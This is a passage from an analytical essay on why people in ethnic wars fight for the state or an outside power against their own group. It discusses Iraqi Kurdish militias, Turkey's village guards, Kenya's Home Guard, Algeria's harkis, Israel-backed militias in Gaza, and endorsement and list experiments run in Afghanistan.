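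The regime also recruited from the north's minorities, including Turkomans and Yazidis. Turkomans are not Kurds, so those who joined were not ethnic defectors. Yazidis speak Kurdish but have their own religion, and they disagreed about whether they were Kurds. The regime often recorded them as Arabs, who could not join the battalions. When many Yazidis resisted conscription into other forces, officials let some join the battalions and recorded them as Kurds. Whether a Yazidi militiaman counted as an ethnic defector could therefore depend on how officials had recorded him.

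Voller gives no wage figures. The rewards he describes are weapons, uniforms, identity cards and prestige. One instruction suggested posting guards outside mustashars' homes so that the mustashars could brag. During the war with Iran in the 1980s, the main attraction was probably that militiamen did not have to go to the front. Kurdish deserters from the army bribed mustashars to take them in. A man who joined to avoid the front need not have had any opinion about the state's war with Kurdish rebels.

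Many recruits were unreliable. An intelligence report from May 1968, shortly before the Baath took power, describes fursan leaders plotting with Barzani to assassinate government agents. Later reports describe militiamen who handed their weapons to the rebels or lent them identity cards that let them travel safely. In 1984 intelligence officers told Baghdad that one battalion did only simple defence in its own tribal area. The regime came to use the battalions mostly to guard warehouses, under the watch of the Baath Party's own militia, and to raid villages it suspected of sheltering rebels.

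Voller concludes that military needs alone can't explain why Baghdad kept the battalions for so long. But the battalions helped the army in its long war with Iran by guarding warehouses, which freed soldiers for the front. Either a need for manpower or a wish to divide the Kurds could explain most of the documents, and Voller does not claim to have ruled out the need for manpower.

The policy did make enemies among Kurds. When the government signed a peace agreement with the KDP in 1970, Kurdish nationalists burned the militia leaders' property and drove them from their villages. A year later, a group of chiefs complained to the government that their loyalty had made Barzani their enemy, and swore that opposing him had been a mistake. Yet they still had to turn to Baghdad, which is the dependence that Voller's argument predicts.

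The enmity did not last. After the 1991 Gulf War, Baghdad had to withdraw from the Kurdish provinces. The KDP and the PUK formed a government there, disbanded the militias and made peace with their leaders.

### Sudan's National Guard

The Arab and Muslim elite of the north dominated Sudan's governments, which tried to impose Arabic culture and Islam on the south. The southern rebels, known as the Anyanya, came from a population of about 65 ethnic groups. In 1964 security officials in the southern region of Equatoria decided to arm chiefs they considered loyal. The government later tried to organise such militias into a National Guard.

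It chose groups that had quarrels with supporters of the rebels. The Toposa, for example, had a history of cattle raids and other conflicts with their Dinka and Boya neighbours. In 1962 the authorities were still stopping the Toposa from getting weapons from Ethiopia, to prevent tribal feuds. By 1965 they were instructing Toposa chiefs to attack their neighbours, and the police removed a checkpoint that had controlled Toposa movements.

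The head of the security committee in Maridi district said in 1965 that the militias' first use was to encourage peaceful southerners and demoralise the rebels. He explained that the rebels had believed their only enemies were northerners, and now they saw people of their own race fighting them.

The National Guard was no better at fighting than the Iraqi battalions. According to a 1965 report from Maridi, only one chief had managed to push the rebels back. Guards took cattle from villagers, including people in their own communities, and some passed government equipment to the rebels for money or out of solidarity. In 1967 the army rejected a proposal to let guards replace its soldiers in Maridi, and its representative said, "we do not entirely trust them". The prime minister, Sadiq al-Mahdi, had announced in 1966 that he would abolish the militias, but they stayed in service until the war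 ended.

It is debatable whether these men were ethnic defectors. A Toposa who raided a Dinka village was attacking a different ethnic group. He betrayed his own people only if all southerners were one people, as the rebels believed and the official in Maridi assumed. Voller found no document that directly connects militia service with loyalty to Khartoum. But the rebels deepened the split by burning villages that supplied guards and calling whole groups traitors, including the Toposa, even though some Toposa had joined the rebellion. After the 1972 peace agreement, the government stopped supporting the militias and left them at the mercy of former rebels, who now held office in the south.

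For both countries, there is much stronger evidence of what officials wanted than of how many people changed sides because of the militias. Voller also acknowledges that officials may have discovered the militias' political uses only after years of employing them. If so, the wish to cause defection better explains why governments kept the militias than why they created them.

### Turkey's village guards

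In 1984 the PKK began an insurgency in Turkey's Kurdish southeast. On 26 March 1985 Turkey amended its 1924 Village Law to create a paid local militia, the village guards, which still exists. The army needed them because it had too few men in the region and did not know the terrain or the people, according to Güngör (2025) in *Türkiye’de Güvenlik Koruculuğu Sistemi*, a report for a Turkish political party that wants to keep and reform the system. The guards were supposed to defend their own villages until soldiers arrived, but they also went on patrols and operations, guided soldiers through the mountains and told them which neighbours sympathised with the PKK.

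Besides these military reasons, the state also found a political use for the guards, most of whom were Kurds. According to Al-Monitor (2016), the state cited the need for the system as proof that most Kurds opposed the PKK. The PKK called the guards traitors and accused the state of setting Kurds against one another. Both sides therefore treated the guards' ethnicity as important, as Voller's argument would predict. But without internal files like those from Iraq, it is hard to tell whether Turkish officials planned to divide the Kurds or took advantage of the division afterwards.

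Güngör puts the first intake at 7,250 guards in 13 provinces, although his provincial figures add up to only 6,357. Turkey also armed unpaid volunteers. Güngör dates them to the same reform, while a parliamentary question published by the Turkish parliament (TBMM) dates them to 1993. By 2013, there were at least 59,000 paid guards and another 23,000 armed volunteers (Al-Monitor 2013).

Guards have always outnumbered PKK fighters, who peaked at 11,000 in the early 1990s. This is weak evidence that the PKK had little popular support, though Al-Monitor (2014) reports that supporters of the system see it as a sign of that. A guard could live at home and draw a salary, while a PKK fighter had to leave his family for the mountains and risk prison or death. Many people who sympathised with the PKK would never have done that, and many guards may have cared more about the salary than about the PKK.

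Some guards also had little choice. Military operations in the 1990s emptied villages in the southeast and displaced hundreds of thousands of people, according to a Human Rights Watch report cited in The National's *After 40 years, can Turkey find peace with the PKK?* *Türkiye’de Koruculuk Sistemi* (2013), by Göç-Der, an association of displaced people, names the guard system as an important cause of this forced migration. The usual explanation is that the army asked villages to supply guards, treated refusal as support for the PKK, and drove out many who refused.

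Nobody outside the state knows how many villages joined under this kind of threat. Göç-Der complains that the state withholds information about the guards on security grounds and has kept even the regulation governing them secret. Unemployment in the region was high, so other villages probably joined mainly for the wages.

Kaufmann's point that people can't stay neutral in an ethnic war seems right for many Kurdish villages, which had to fear the army if they refused to supply guards and the PKK if they agreed. But because the Turkish army was willing to arm Kurds, this pressure pushed tens of thousands of them towards the state instead of their own group.

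### How the PKK's violence worked against it

The PKK murdered thousands of suspected defectors to deter others, according to Kalyvas, whose account Souleimanov and colleagues repeat.

Such killings deter people who can still avoid becoming targets. A PKK fighter who was thinking of surrendering could stay with the PKK, and a villager who wanted a guard's salary could decide not to enlist. But if the PKK would kill a man who was already a guard even after he quit, giving up his gun only made him easier to kill, and the army was his best protection. Killing a guard could also lead his relatives to join the militia for protection or revenge, even if it deterred his neighbours from joining.

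Which effect was stronger in a village probably depended on who controlled it, as Kalyvas's theory predicts. The PKK also killed people on suspicion. The more often its suspicions were wrong, the less staying loyal protected anyone, which weakened the deterrent.

The number of guards grew roughly eightfold between 1985 and 2013, so the killings did not stop recruitment. They may still have deterred some people. The number also depended on how many guards the state was willing to pay and how hard the army pressed villages, and it might have grown faster without the killings.

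Joining the guards did not always mean breaking with the PKK. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in 2013 that more than 5,000 guards had been charged since 1985 with offences including aiding the PKK, kidnapping, smuggling, theft and rape, but it gave no separate figure for charges involving the PKK. Souleimanov and colleagues also mention PKK members who defected to the Turkish military and later returned to the PKK.

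The guards made enemies among other Kurds. Göç-Der says that guards moved into the houses of displaced villagers or seized their land, which gave them a personal interest in keeping the owners away. One person told Dawn that they hated the guards more than they hated Turkish soldiers. For people like this, the war had become partly a dispute with other Kurds over homes and land, which peace between the PKK and the state would not settle.

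### Why few people defect to the weaker side

Kalyvas remarks that ethnic Turks would be hard to find in the PKK. The difference in what each side could offer explains this better than Turks being more loyal to their group than Kurds were. The Turkish state could pay tens of thousands of salaries, arm whole villages and protect them with its army. The PKK had no comparable income and controlled no place where a Turkish recruit could live safely with his family, and he would have faced prison if he went home.

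The two sides also had different opportunities to recruit. The war was mainly in the Kurdish southeast, so the army could pressure Kurdish villages every day, while most Turks lived far from the PKK. A Kurd could become a guard because of a local feud and go on living among Kurds, whereas a Turk who joined the PKK would have had to leave his own community to fight for another group's rights.

If power matters this much, soldiers should join rebels more often when the state is weak. Souleimanov and colleagues find that this happens in wars where the army is weak or corrupt, citing Cuban soldiers who left the dictator Fulgencio Batista for Fidel Castro's rebels. The Kurdish militia leaders in Iraq also made peace with the KDP and the PUK once Baghdad had lost the Kurdish provinces.

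Neither example is a perfect test. The Cuban soldiers did not cross an ethnic line, and the Iraqi chiefs were returning to their own ethnic group, so both ethnicity and power gave them reason to switch. The best evidence would be large numbers of people from a dominant group joining a minority's rebellion as it became the stronger side. Without such evidence, power remains the likelier explanation, but a shared identity may still add to people's reluctance to join the weaker side. The lack of Turkish defectors is weak evidence of Turks' loyalty, because hardly anyone pressed them to defect or gave them an incentive to do so.

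### The guards since the PKK's dissolution

Global Voices' *PKK announces its decision to lay down arms* (2025) reports that the PKK declared a ceasefire on 1 March 2025 and announced on 12 May that it would end its armed struggle. In July, thirty PKK members burned their weapons at a ceremony in northern Iraq. Iraqi and Sudanese militiamen had suffered when their governments made peace with the rebels, and some Turkish politicians worried about the guards. A parliamentary question published by TBMM warned that fears for the guards' lives had grown since the announcement and asked the government to protect them.

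The guards had raised the same fear during an earlier peace process, from 2013 to 2015. Several told The Independent that they would not give up their weapons because former enemies might take revenge. The newspaper also interviewed a woman named Ucarlar, who thought this fear was probably unfounded. She said the state had hired more guards since the talks began, and that many parties had promised to abolish the system but none had done so. After the talks collapsed, the system became more permanent. The government renamed the members "security guards", and by 2021 they were taking part in operations outside Turkey, according to the opposition politician Türkkan (2021).

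The current process has so far dealt mainly with the PKK's members. TBMM's *Millî Dayanışma, Kardeşlik ve Demokrasi Komisyonu Raporu* (2026), the report of a parliamentary commission on the peace process, has a section on their future but none on the future of the guards. In August 2026 parliament passed a law offering former PKK members a partial amnesty, which Krzyżanowska and Michalski's *Turkey* (2026) describes as a way for them to return to civilian life. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026) explains that the law's measures can begin only after the security agencies establish that the PKK has surrendered all its weapons and the National Security Council confirms it. This had not happened by 18 September, when the justice minister repeated the conditions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Justice minister outlines conditions for applying PKK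 disarmament law*.

Meanwhile the guards have kept their jobs. Haberler's *Köy korucularına 'kır bekçisi' önerisi* (2026) reports a proposal to make them rural watchmen, work that does not depend on a war. In October the deputy interior minister met representatives of the guards and of families of the dead and wounded (Haberler, *İçişleri Bakan Yardımcısı Ali Çelik, güvenlik korucuları ve şehit-gazi aileleri temsilcileriyle görüştü*, 2026). The guards complain mostly about money and status. Dalkılıç's *Kırsal Güvenliğin Görünmeyen Gücü* (2026) reports that they still earn about the minimum wage, do not count as civil servants and consider their pensions inadequate.

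## Kenya, Algeria and Gaza: people who fought for an outside power

Turkey's village guards served the government of their own country. The Kikuyu who fought for Britain in colonial Kenya and the Algerian Muslims who fought for France served empires run by people of another race or religion, and had fewer rights than European settlers. The Palestinians who fight Hamas with Israeli weapons depend on a foreign army at war in their own territory. The wide gap between patron and recruit did not stop Britain and France from arming tens of thousands of local fighters, though Israel has found far fewer.

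### The Kikuyu Home Guard

In October 1952 Kenya's colonial government declared a state of emergency against Mau Mau, an armed movement that bound its supporters by oath. Mau Mau promised *ithaka na wiathi*, usually translated as land and freedom. European settlers had taken much of the highlands, and many Kikuyu landowners had evicted their landless tenants. Both the rebels and the "loyalists" who opposed them came mainly from the Kikuyu and two related peoples, the Embu and the Meru. The British organised many loyalists into a militia called the Home Guard.

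The National Army Museum in London says the Home Guard eventually had 25,000 men, which is at least as high as most estimates of the number of rebels in the forests. The historian Daniel Branch concludes in *Defeating Mau Mau, Creating Kenya* (2009) that as many Kikuyu fought for the government as joined the rebellion. His count of those who joined can't include everyone who took the Mau Mau oath, because perhaps 90 per cent of the local population took it, many of them under threat, according to his earlier article *The Enemy Within* (2007).

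Colonial statistics recorded the deaths of 11,500 Mau Mau fighters, 1,800 loyalists and 32 European settlers. The real total was probably higher, but the official figures show how much of the war was fought among Africans. A Mau Mau activist captured in March 1954 told his interrogators that the rebels' main enemies were the Home Guards, not the Europeans.

### What the loyalists wanted

Many loyalists had reasons that had little to do with Britain. Kariuki Kiruma joined the Home Guard after Mau Mau killed his brother. Jeremiah Nyagah, a devout Christian who later became a politician, wrote that he would rather die than take the oath. Others disliked the militants from Nairobi, or had quarrels with neighbours on the other side. Some had no choice. In one part of Fort Hall district the authorities conscripted up to 30 per cent of the Home Guard, and some local officials enlisted known Mau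 Mau supporters to watch them.

Land mattered to both rebels and loyalists because a man without it could hardly achieve *wiathi*. Branch translates the word as "self-mastery", the standing of an adult who works for himself, supports a household and can therefore speak in public affairs. Both sides wanted self-mastery but disagreed about how to get it. In November 1954 a loyalist named Francis Gatheru wrote to a newspaper that people had taken the oath because Mau Mau promised them land and freedom. He argued that they had received the opposite, so they should now do the opposite of what they had sworn.

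At first the loyalists had little to gain. The Home Guard was unpaid, and even the benefits the government announced in December 1953 were worth only 15 shillings a month to a full-time guard, half of what labour gangs in Fort Hall could in theory earn. Mau Mau supporters taunted the guards with "You work for nothing". Some 1,252 loyalists died in the first two years. A wish for land can't explain why people joined this early, unless they trusted the government's vague promises. Faith, revenge and compulsion are more plausible reasons, and chiefs and headmen were already targets.

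Loyalism became much more popular from mid-1954. In April the British had sealed off Nairobi for a month, screened its roughly 50,000 Kikuyu, Embu and Meru residents and detained 24,100 of them, which cut the rebels' supply lines. They also forced rural people into fortified villages built around Home Guard posts. Loyalists began to receive trading licences, jobs, school fees and the land of evicted Mau Mau suspects. A fighter captured in June said many people who had taken the oath now saw loyalism as a better way to achieve Mau Mau's aims, because they expected the government to reward them with land.

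Kalyvas's theory of territorial control would predict this shift, but so would a simple theory of rewards, and control and rewards increased together. Detention was another reason to change sides. Estimates of how many people the British detained range from 100,000 to 320,000, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Fighting the Mau Mau by Huw Bennett*.

Much of the evidence on what loyalists believed comes from letters to newspapers that the government had set up. Branch acknowledges that officials circulated the letters as propaganda, but finds them more complex than the official line and full of ideas about work and virtue from Kikuyu pamphlets written before the war. This is good evidence that loyalism had local roots, but weaker evidence that any particular writer was sincere, since in 1954 anyone the authorities suspected of supporting Mau Mau had reason to declare in print that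 they opposed it.

Some Home Guards helped both sides. One group sheltered Mau Mau fighters who were planning to attack a different unit. Another helped attack a lorry to free Mau Mau prisoners. Such help became less common as the government grew stronger and the rebels, driven away from their home areas, began to prey on villagers to survive.

### Captured rebels sent back into the forest

The British also turned captured Mau Mau fighters against their former comrades. Frank Kitson, a British army officer, and Ian Henderson, a police officer who had grown up in Kenya and spoke Kikuyu, ran units known as pseudo-gangs. Members of the pseudo-gangs dressed as forest fighters, used the rebels' passwords and habits to approach real gangs, then captured or killed them. In 1956 teams of former rebels helped hunt down Dedan Kimathi, the best-known Mau Mau commander still at large.

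These men had sworn oaths against the government and fought it, some until a few weeks before they changed sides. But carrying a weapon was a capital offence, and the colony hanged more than a thousand people during the emergency. A prisoner who agreed to cooperate could avoid hanging, get food and medical care, and perhaps earn a reward. The threat of execution was probably at least as persuasive as the officers who ran the pseudo-gangs. The best-known accounts come from those officers, who tended to emphasise their own skill at winning prisoners over.

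### What loyalists kept after independence

In January 1955 the governor, Sir Evelyn Baring, told the Home Guard in Fort Hall, "You have earned the right to lead your people". The government largely kept this promise. It was merging farmers' scattered plots into single holdings with private titles, and it let loyalists run the process. Officials in Fort Hall expected them to assign land to themselves and their friends. Only people who had not taken the oath could get a licence to grow coffee, a valuable export crop. Loyalists could also travel to look for work, while many former detainees had to stay in their home areas.

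The British also protected loyalists from prosecution. Home Guards had murdered, raped and robbed so many villagers that the government disbanded the force in early 1955 and replaced it with a better-supervised tribal police. The historian David Anderson argues in *Making the Loyalist Bargain* (2017) that the amnesties of these years encouraged rebels to surrender, but served mainly to keep loyalists from deserting for fear of being tried for their abuses. Britain needed loyalist support both before and after independence in 1963.

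Not every loyalist did well. Chiefs and headmen lost influence to younger, university-educated Africans, and by 1959 most loyalists in Nyeri district had left to find work elsewhere. But independence did not bring the rebels to power. Jomo Kenyatta, the first president, had spent years in British detention as an alleged Mau Mau leader, yet he asked Kenyans to forget the past and left the new land titles in place. His government also relied on African administrators the British had appointed, many with loyalist backgrounds.

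### The harkis in Algeria

France had ruled Algeria since the nineteenth century and legally treated it as part of France, although its roughly nine million Muslims had much less political power than its one million European settlers. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began a war for independence in 1954. Muslims who fought for France as auxiliaries became known as harkis, after the *harka*, a mobile unit attached to the French army. Strictly speaking, the word excludes village self-defence groups, other auxiliaries and regular soldiers.

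Harkis in the strict sense numbered about 60,000 at their peak around 1960. Muslim auxiliaries of all kinds numbered roughly 150,000 near the end of the war, and tens of thousands more Muslims served in the regular French army. The FLN probably had about 20,000 regular fighters inside Algeria at their height in 1958 and fewer later, though it also had part-time helpers and a larger army waiting in Tunisia and Morocco. So Algerian Muslims in French service clearly outnumbered the rebels fighting in the country. However, many of the Muslims in the regular French army were conscripts, and many villages formed self-defence groups because the army had told them to.

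The French army first hired the harkis by the day, as civilian labourers, and did not give them the rights of French soldiers. The pay still attracted men, because the war had ruined the countryside. The army had moved some two million people into camps, often away from their fields, which left many families with no other income.

The FLN's violence also drove recruits to the French. In May 1957 its fighters killed about 300 people around Melouza, an area they accused of supporting a rival nationalist group, the Algerian National Movement. Mohammed Bellounis, a commander in the rival group, then accepted French weapons to fight the FLN while still calling for Algerian independence. His decision fits Staniland's theory of fratricidal flipping well. The alliance broke down, and French forces killed Bellounis in 1958.

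Other men enlisted because a relative had, because their village feared the FLN, or because French officers had publicly compromised them, leaving them nowhere safe to go. Captured rebels joined to escape prison or worse. Some veterans of the French army felt real loyalty to it, but few harkis seem to have enlisted mainly to keep Algeria French. Much of the testimony comes from survivors who settled in France, and it may be skewed. Survivors who wanted recognition from the French state had reason to stress their loyalty, and those accused of treason had reason to stress poverty and duress.

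### France's withdrawal in 1962

In March 1962 France and the FLN signed the Evian Accords, which ended the war and promised that nobody would face reprisals for acts committed before the ceasefire. The French army disarmed most auxiliaries and offered the harkis a place in the regular army, a temporary civilian contract, or a bonus for going home. Most took the bonus. In May Louis Joxe, the minister for Algerian affairs, ordered officers to stop bringing harkis to France on their own initiative, and said those who arrived outside the official scheme would be sent back.

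The killings became widespread after independence in July. French troops were still in the country but mostly had orders not to intervene. Some officers disobeyed and smuggled their men out. By the end of the decade, perhaps 90,000 people, including wives and children, had reached France. Many lived for years in isolated camps.

Estimates of the number of harkis killed range from about 10,000 to 150,000. The highest figure comes largely from applying one official's estimate for a single district to the whole country. That method is unreliable because the violence varied greatly from place to place, and many former harkis survived in Algeria, some after imprisonment or forced labour. The lowest estimates may miss unrecorded killings in remote villages. A death toll in the tens of thousands is plausible, but the evidence does not allow a precise figure. In 2016 President François Hollande acknowledged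 that French governments were responsible for abandoning the harkis.

The harkis could have seen some of this coming, but only late. In 1958 Charles de Gaulle told crowds in Algeria that all its inhabitants would be fully French, and army officers kept telling villagers that France would stay. In September 1959 he offered Algerians self-determination, which made independence a real possibility. France had also left many Vietnamese allies behind when it lost Indochina in 1954. French officers knew this well, but a shepherd recruited in the mountains of eastern Algeria probably did not. By the time de Gaulle's intentions were clear, a harki had already made enemies in the FLN, even if he then gave up his rifle. Even in 1962, most of those who took the bonus must have thought they could live safely at home.

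### Why Britain's allies fared better

Britain left Kenya only seventeen months after France left Algeria, and Britain's helpers, like France's, had committed atrocities against their neighbours. The main difference was who governed next. Britain had defeated Mau Mau by 1956 and spent the following years handing land and offices to loyalists. When Britain left, the loyalists could defend many of these gains without British soldiers. France had also weakened the FLN militarily, but it handed Algeria to the FLN within months of the ceasefire. The harkis had only French protection, which they lost when the army left.

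Loyalists in Kenya were luckier than the harkis, but those who joined early could not have known they would be. In 1953 the British had made vague promises, and nobody could be sure who would rule the country ten years later.

Ethnic distance from the French did not stop Algerians from enlisting, although more of them might have served a government they saw as their own. It may have mattered more when France had to decide whom to rescue. In July 1962 France let European settlers keep their French nationality automatically, but most Algerian Muslims had to come to France and apply for it. The government also accepted hundreds of thousands of settlers that year while trying to limit the arrival of harkis. Ethnic distance can't be the whole explanation, since the British were just as distant from the Kikuyu. But Britain could reward its allies with land in Kenya, whereas saving the harkis meant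 admitting large numbers of Algerians to France.

### Israel's allies in Gaza

Some Palestinians in Gaza are fighting Hamas with Israeli help. Hamas, an Islamist movement, took control of the territory in 2007 by defeating forces loyal to Fatah, the party that dominates the Palestinian Authority. Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, and war followed. Since a ceasefire in October 2025, Israel has held more than half of the territory and Hamas the rest. The fighting is not purely a civil war, because Israelis and Gazans did not live under one government when it began.

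Yasser Abu Shabab, a member of a Bedouin clan, founded the best known of these groups, the Popular Forces, around Rafah in 2024. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged in June 2025 that Israel had "activated" clans opposed to Hamas. Michaeli, Kubovich and Khoury (2026) investigated the militias for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, using satellite images, the groups' own videos and interviews with Israeli soldiers. In *Le milizie di Gaza al servizio di Israele*, they concluded that the militias had become an operational arm of the Israeli army and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service.

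The five main groups are all based in areas under Israeli control. In *Israel's Gaza militia experiment nears its end*, the Israeli analyst Michael Milshtein (2026) estimates that together they have several thousand members at most, and that the Popular Forces are the largest group. Michaeli and colleagues write that some groups have hundreds of members, while the groups' videos show dozens of armed men. Even several thousand would be a tiny share of Gaza's population of about two million. This could mean that the gap between Israel and Gazans discourages collaboration more than the gap between Britain and the Kikuyu did. But most Gazans live in the part that Hamas controls, where joining would be extremely dangerous, so Kalyvas's theory would predict few recruits anyway. Israel's destruction of Gaza gave people another reason to refuse.

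The recruits' motives are harder to establish than in Kenya, because most of their side's public statements come from commanders. Milshtein reports that most commanders and members are identified with Fatah and once served in the Palestinian Authority's security forces, so an old political rivalry probably matters. Some had criminal records, and Michaeli and colleagues describe former gang leaders and drug dealers who exploited the chaos of the war. They and Milshtein accuse militiamen of looting.

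Revenge is another likely motive. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli-backed militias in Gaza believe Hamas will not disarm*, a source linked to the militias said that families whose relatives Hamas had tortured or killed were waiting to settle scores. In Halabi's *Will Hamas disarm?* (2026), the commander Hussam al-Astal predicts that if Hamas's men gave up their weapons, "the people", not the militias, would kill them. Such statements also benefit commanders who want to seem popular.

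The militias have been useful to Israel. They search tunnels and report on Hamas positions, and in September 2026 one of them seized a senior Hamas figure deep inside Gaza. Israeli ground fire and air strikes covered its escape, according to The Jerusalem Post's *How are anti-Hamas militias in Gaza operating alongside Israel?*. But an Israeli air force officer told Michaeli and colleagues that while protecting militiamen with a drone, he had watched them shoot at people and loot and burn buildings. Information collected by the United Nations indicates that some militiamen worked with the Israeli army to drive residents from their homes.

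Few Palestinians seem to regard these groups as legitimate. Milshtein writes that Gaza's major clans have mostly kept their distance from them. Hamas itself has lost a lot of support, according to the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research's *PSR findings Palestinian Public Opinion August 2026* (2026), but most of the Palestinians surveyed still opposed disarming it before Israel withdraws completely from Gaza. People can evidently turn against Hamas without supporting its enemies.

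The Jerusalem Post's *New anti-Hamas Palestinian militia reportedly active in Gaza* reports that a group that appeared in November 2026 claims to be independent of Israel and of the militias Israel supports. The claim suggests that Israeli backing is a handicap. The group's leader, the community activist Khaled Abu Musbah, says he is in Deir al-Balah, in the part of Gaza that Hamas controls. He accuses Hamas of killings, torture and stealing aid, and appeals to Arab, Muslim and European governments for help. Nobody has shown how many fighters the group has or whether it is independent.

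### What Israel has promised its allies

Israel's promise to the militias has depended on its army staying. On 1 July 2026 the defence minister, Israel Katz, said troops would remain in parts of Gaza indefinitely, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Defense Minister Says Troops to Stay ‘Indefinitely’ in Lebanon, Syria, Gaza* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Hamas agrees to disarm under Trump plan, but no word from Israel* (2026) reports that later that month Hamas accepted an American-backed plan under which it would hand its weapons to a Palestinian committee and Israel would gradually withdraw. At Hamas's insistence, the plan also requires the militias to disarm and bars their members from Gaza's future security forces.

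Hamas has urged Gazans to assassinate leading militiamen, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas calls on Gazans to assassinate key figures in Israeli-backed militias*. The militia leader Abu Shabab died in December 2025, apparently killed by his own men, and his deputy, Ghassan al-Duhaini, took over. In October 2026 a Hamas-aligned security force said it had ambushed one of the militias in Rafah, according to Middle East Monitor's *Gaza resistance security force reports ambush targeting ‘collaborator’ group in Rafah* (2026).

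Israeli security officials have discussed how to protect the militiamen if the army leaves. They expect that these men could never go back to the rest of Gaza, according to a report by Israel's public broadcaster carried in Al-Manar's *خطة الاحتلال الخاصة لمستقبل الميليشيات المسلحة في غزة* (2026). The Shin Bet has proposed settling them in "New Rafah", a city that the United Arab Emirates is supposed to build and a multinational force is supposed to guard. At the end of November, Israel and the Board of Peace, the body overseeing the plan, were still preparing to bring in that force. The militias were still operating, and Israel had not yet had to choose between withdrawing and protecting them.

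These recruits had more warning than the early harkis that an outside power might abandon them. In May 2000 Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon after arming a local force, the South Lebanon Army, for more than two decades. The force collapsed within days. Several thousand members and relatives fled to Israel, and Lebanese courts tried many of those who stayed. Older Gazans would remember this, but a man whom Hamas was already hunting may have had no better protector. People who aren't being hunted can still refuse to join. One Gaza resident told The Jerusalem Post in August that if the militias were dismantled, people would think twice about working with Israel, for fear of being abandoned.

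## Afghanistan and eastern Ukraine: how far ethnicity still decides whom people help

In the wars described so far, people fought their coethnics, so we learn more from them about those who crossed the ethnic line than about those who didn't. We can't learn from interviews with former kadyrovtsy how many Chechens refused to serve Moscow because it was Russian. To find out how much ethnicity keeps people from collaborating, researchers need to question ordinary people, most of whom never joined either side.

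Political scientists did this in Afghanistan in 2011, when the Taliban were fighting the Afghan government and its foreign allies, the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF). Most of the Taliban were Pashtuns, who make up about 40 per cent of the population. Tajiks, the next largest group, make up about 20 per cent.

### How to ask about the Taliban without asking

Villagers could not safely say what they thought of either side. *Support for Combattants* (2011), an early version of an article based on one survey, reports that an average of three other people sat in on each interview and that the Afghan survey firm had negotiated access with elders, militia commanders and Taliban leaders. People who hoped for foreign aid also had a reason to flatter the foreigners. The researchers therefore asked indirect questions.

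An endorsement experiment compares answers to different versions of one question. Suppose interviewers ask 100 randomly chosen men whether they agree with a plan to reform the prisons, and 50 do. They ask another 100 men about the same plan but call it a Taliban proposal, and 62 agree. Apart from chance, the two groups differ only in what they heard, so linking the plan to the Taliban added 12 supporters. If only 40 men in a third group of 100 agree when the plan is said to come from foreign forces, that link reduced support by 10. The men never have to give an opinion of the Taliban, and a listener cannot infer one from any single man's answer.

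In a list experiment, respondents say how many groups on a list they support, but not which ones. Suppose interviewers read 100 men a list of three groups, such as the village council, the local teachers and a football club, and the average answer is 1.6. Another 100 men hear the same list with the Taliban added, and their average is 1.9. The extra 0.3 implies that about 30 per cent of the men support the Taliban. An endorsement experiment can't produce a percentage like this. But a list gives less protection to a man who supports all four groups or none, because a truthful answer reveals his view of the Taliban.

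In 2016, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro tested methods of this kind against an official election result. Indirect questions came closer to the result than direct ones, and endorsement experiments were among the least biased, according to a summary on the teaching website poliscidata. That is only partly reassuring, because a voter who admits an unpopular opinion risks much less than an Afghan villager did. Endorsement experiments also measure something vaguer than loyalty. A man might prefer the Taliban's prison plan because he thinks they would carry it out, even if he would never help them fight.

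### Harm by foreigners and harm by the Taliban

*Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Blair and Imai, 2013) used endorsement experiments with 2,754 men in 204 villages across five mostly Pashtun provinces. The men heard four proposals that both the Taliban and ISAF had publicly supported, including prison reform and direct elections to district councils. Each man was randomly assigned to hear them as proposals from the Taliban, from foreign forces or from nobody in particular. Interviewers had already asked the men whether either side had harmed them or their families in the past year. In an early version of the paper, 37 per cent said ISAF had and 33 per cent said the Taliban had.

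Men harmed by ISAF supported ISAF less and the Taliban more, while men harmed by the Taliban supported the Taliban only a little less and ISAF no more than before. The early version compares how much ISAF's violence raised support for the Taliban with how much the Taliban's violence raised support for ISAF. It estimates that the first effect was larger by 0.42, where 1 means that an endorsement shifts a man's view of the reforms by one standard deviation. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.81, so the difference is probably real but could be anywhere from tiny to large.

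The researchers attribute this to intergroup bias. People tend to excuse harm by their own side as forced by circumstances, but to see harm by outsiders as proof of the outsiders' character. If so, insurgents who mistreat their own group lose less support than a foreign army that mistreats the same people.

This seems to contradict the evidence from Anbar and Kashmir, where violence by insurgents pushed people towards the state. But the men who changed sides there needed protection from people who were trying to kill them, whether or not they liked the Americans or the Indian army. A Pashtun on a Taliban death list might likewise go to ISAF whatever he thought of it, while one whom the Taliban had beaten once could resent them, think no better of ISAF and stay at home.

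Pashtuns reacted differently depending on their tribe. Members of several tribes that had publicly sided with the Taliban supported it slightly more after the Taliban harmed them, while other Pashtuns harmed by the Taliban supported it somewhat less. Violence by ISAF hardly changed support for the Taliban in the pro-Taliban tribes, where support was already high, but raised it sharply among other Pashtuns, who would have been the government's most likely recruits.

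Nobody assigned the harm at random, so it may not have caused the difference in attitudes. In *Hearts and Minds in Afghanistan*, Hanson suggests that the two sides may have harmed different kinds of people, or that villagers blamed whichever side they already opposed. He thinks the researchers provide substantial evidence against both possibilities. Still, in its records ISAF attributed 89 per cent of the incidents that killed or wounded civilians in 2010 to the Taliban, while the villagers blamed the two sides about equally. Part of the gap exists because the survey also counted damage to property. Some villagers may also have held ISAF responsible for Taliban bombs, reasoning that there would have been no bombs without foreign soldiers. That would be a bias too, but it would mean that villagers' loyalties affected their reports of harm, as well as harm affecting their loyalties.

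The bias could change. ISAF sometimes visited families it had harmed and paid them, typically about $2,500. Among men who reported such a visit, the harm had almost no net effect on which side they supported. These families may have been unusually easy to win over, though, because ISAF had approached only 16 per cent of the people who said it had harmed them, and it tended to avoid villages where it expected to be shot at. The Taliban had approached more than 60 per cent of their victims, often with a funeral speech and a little food or kerosene.

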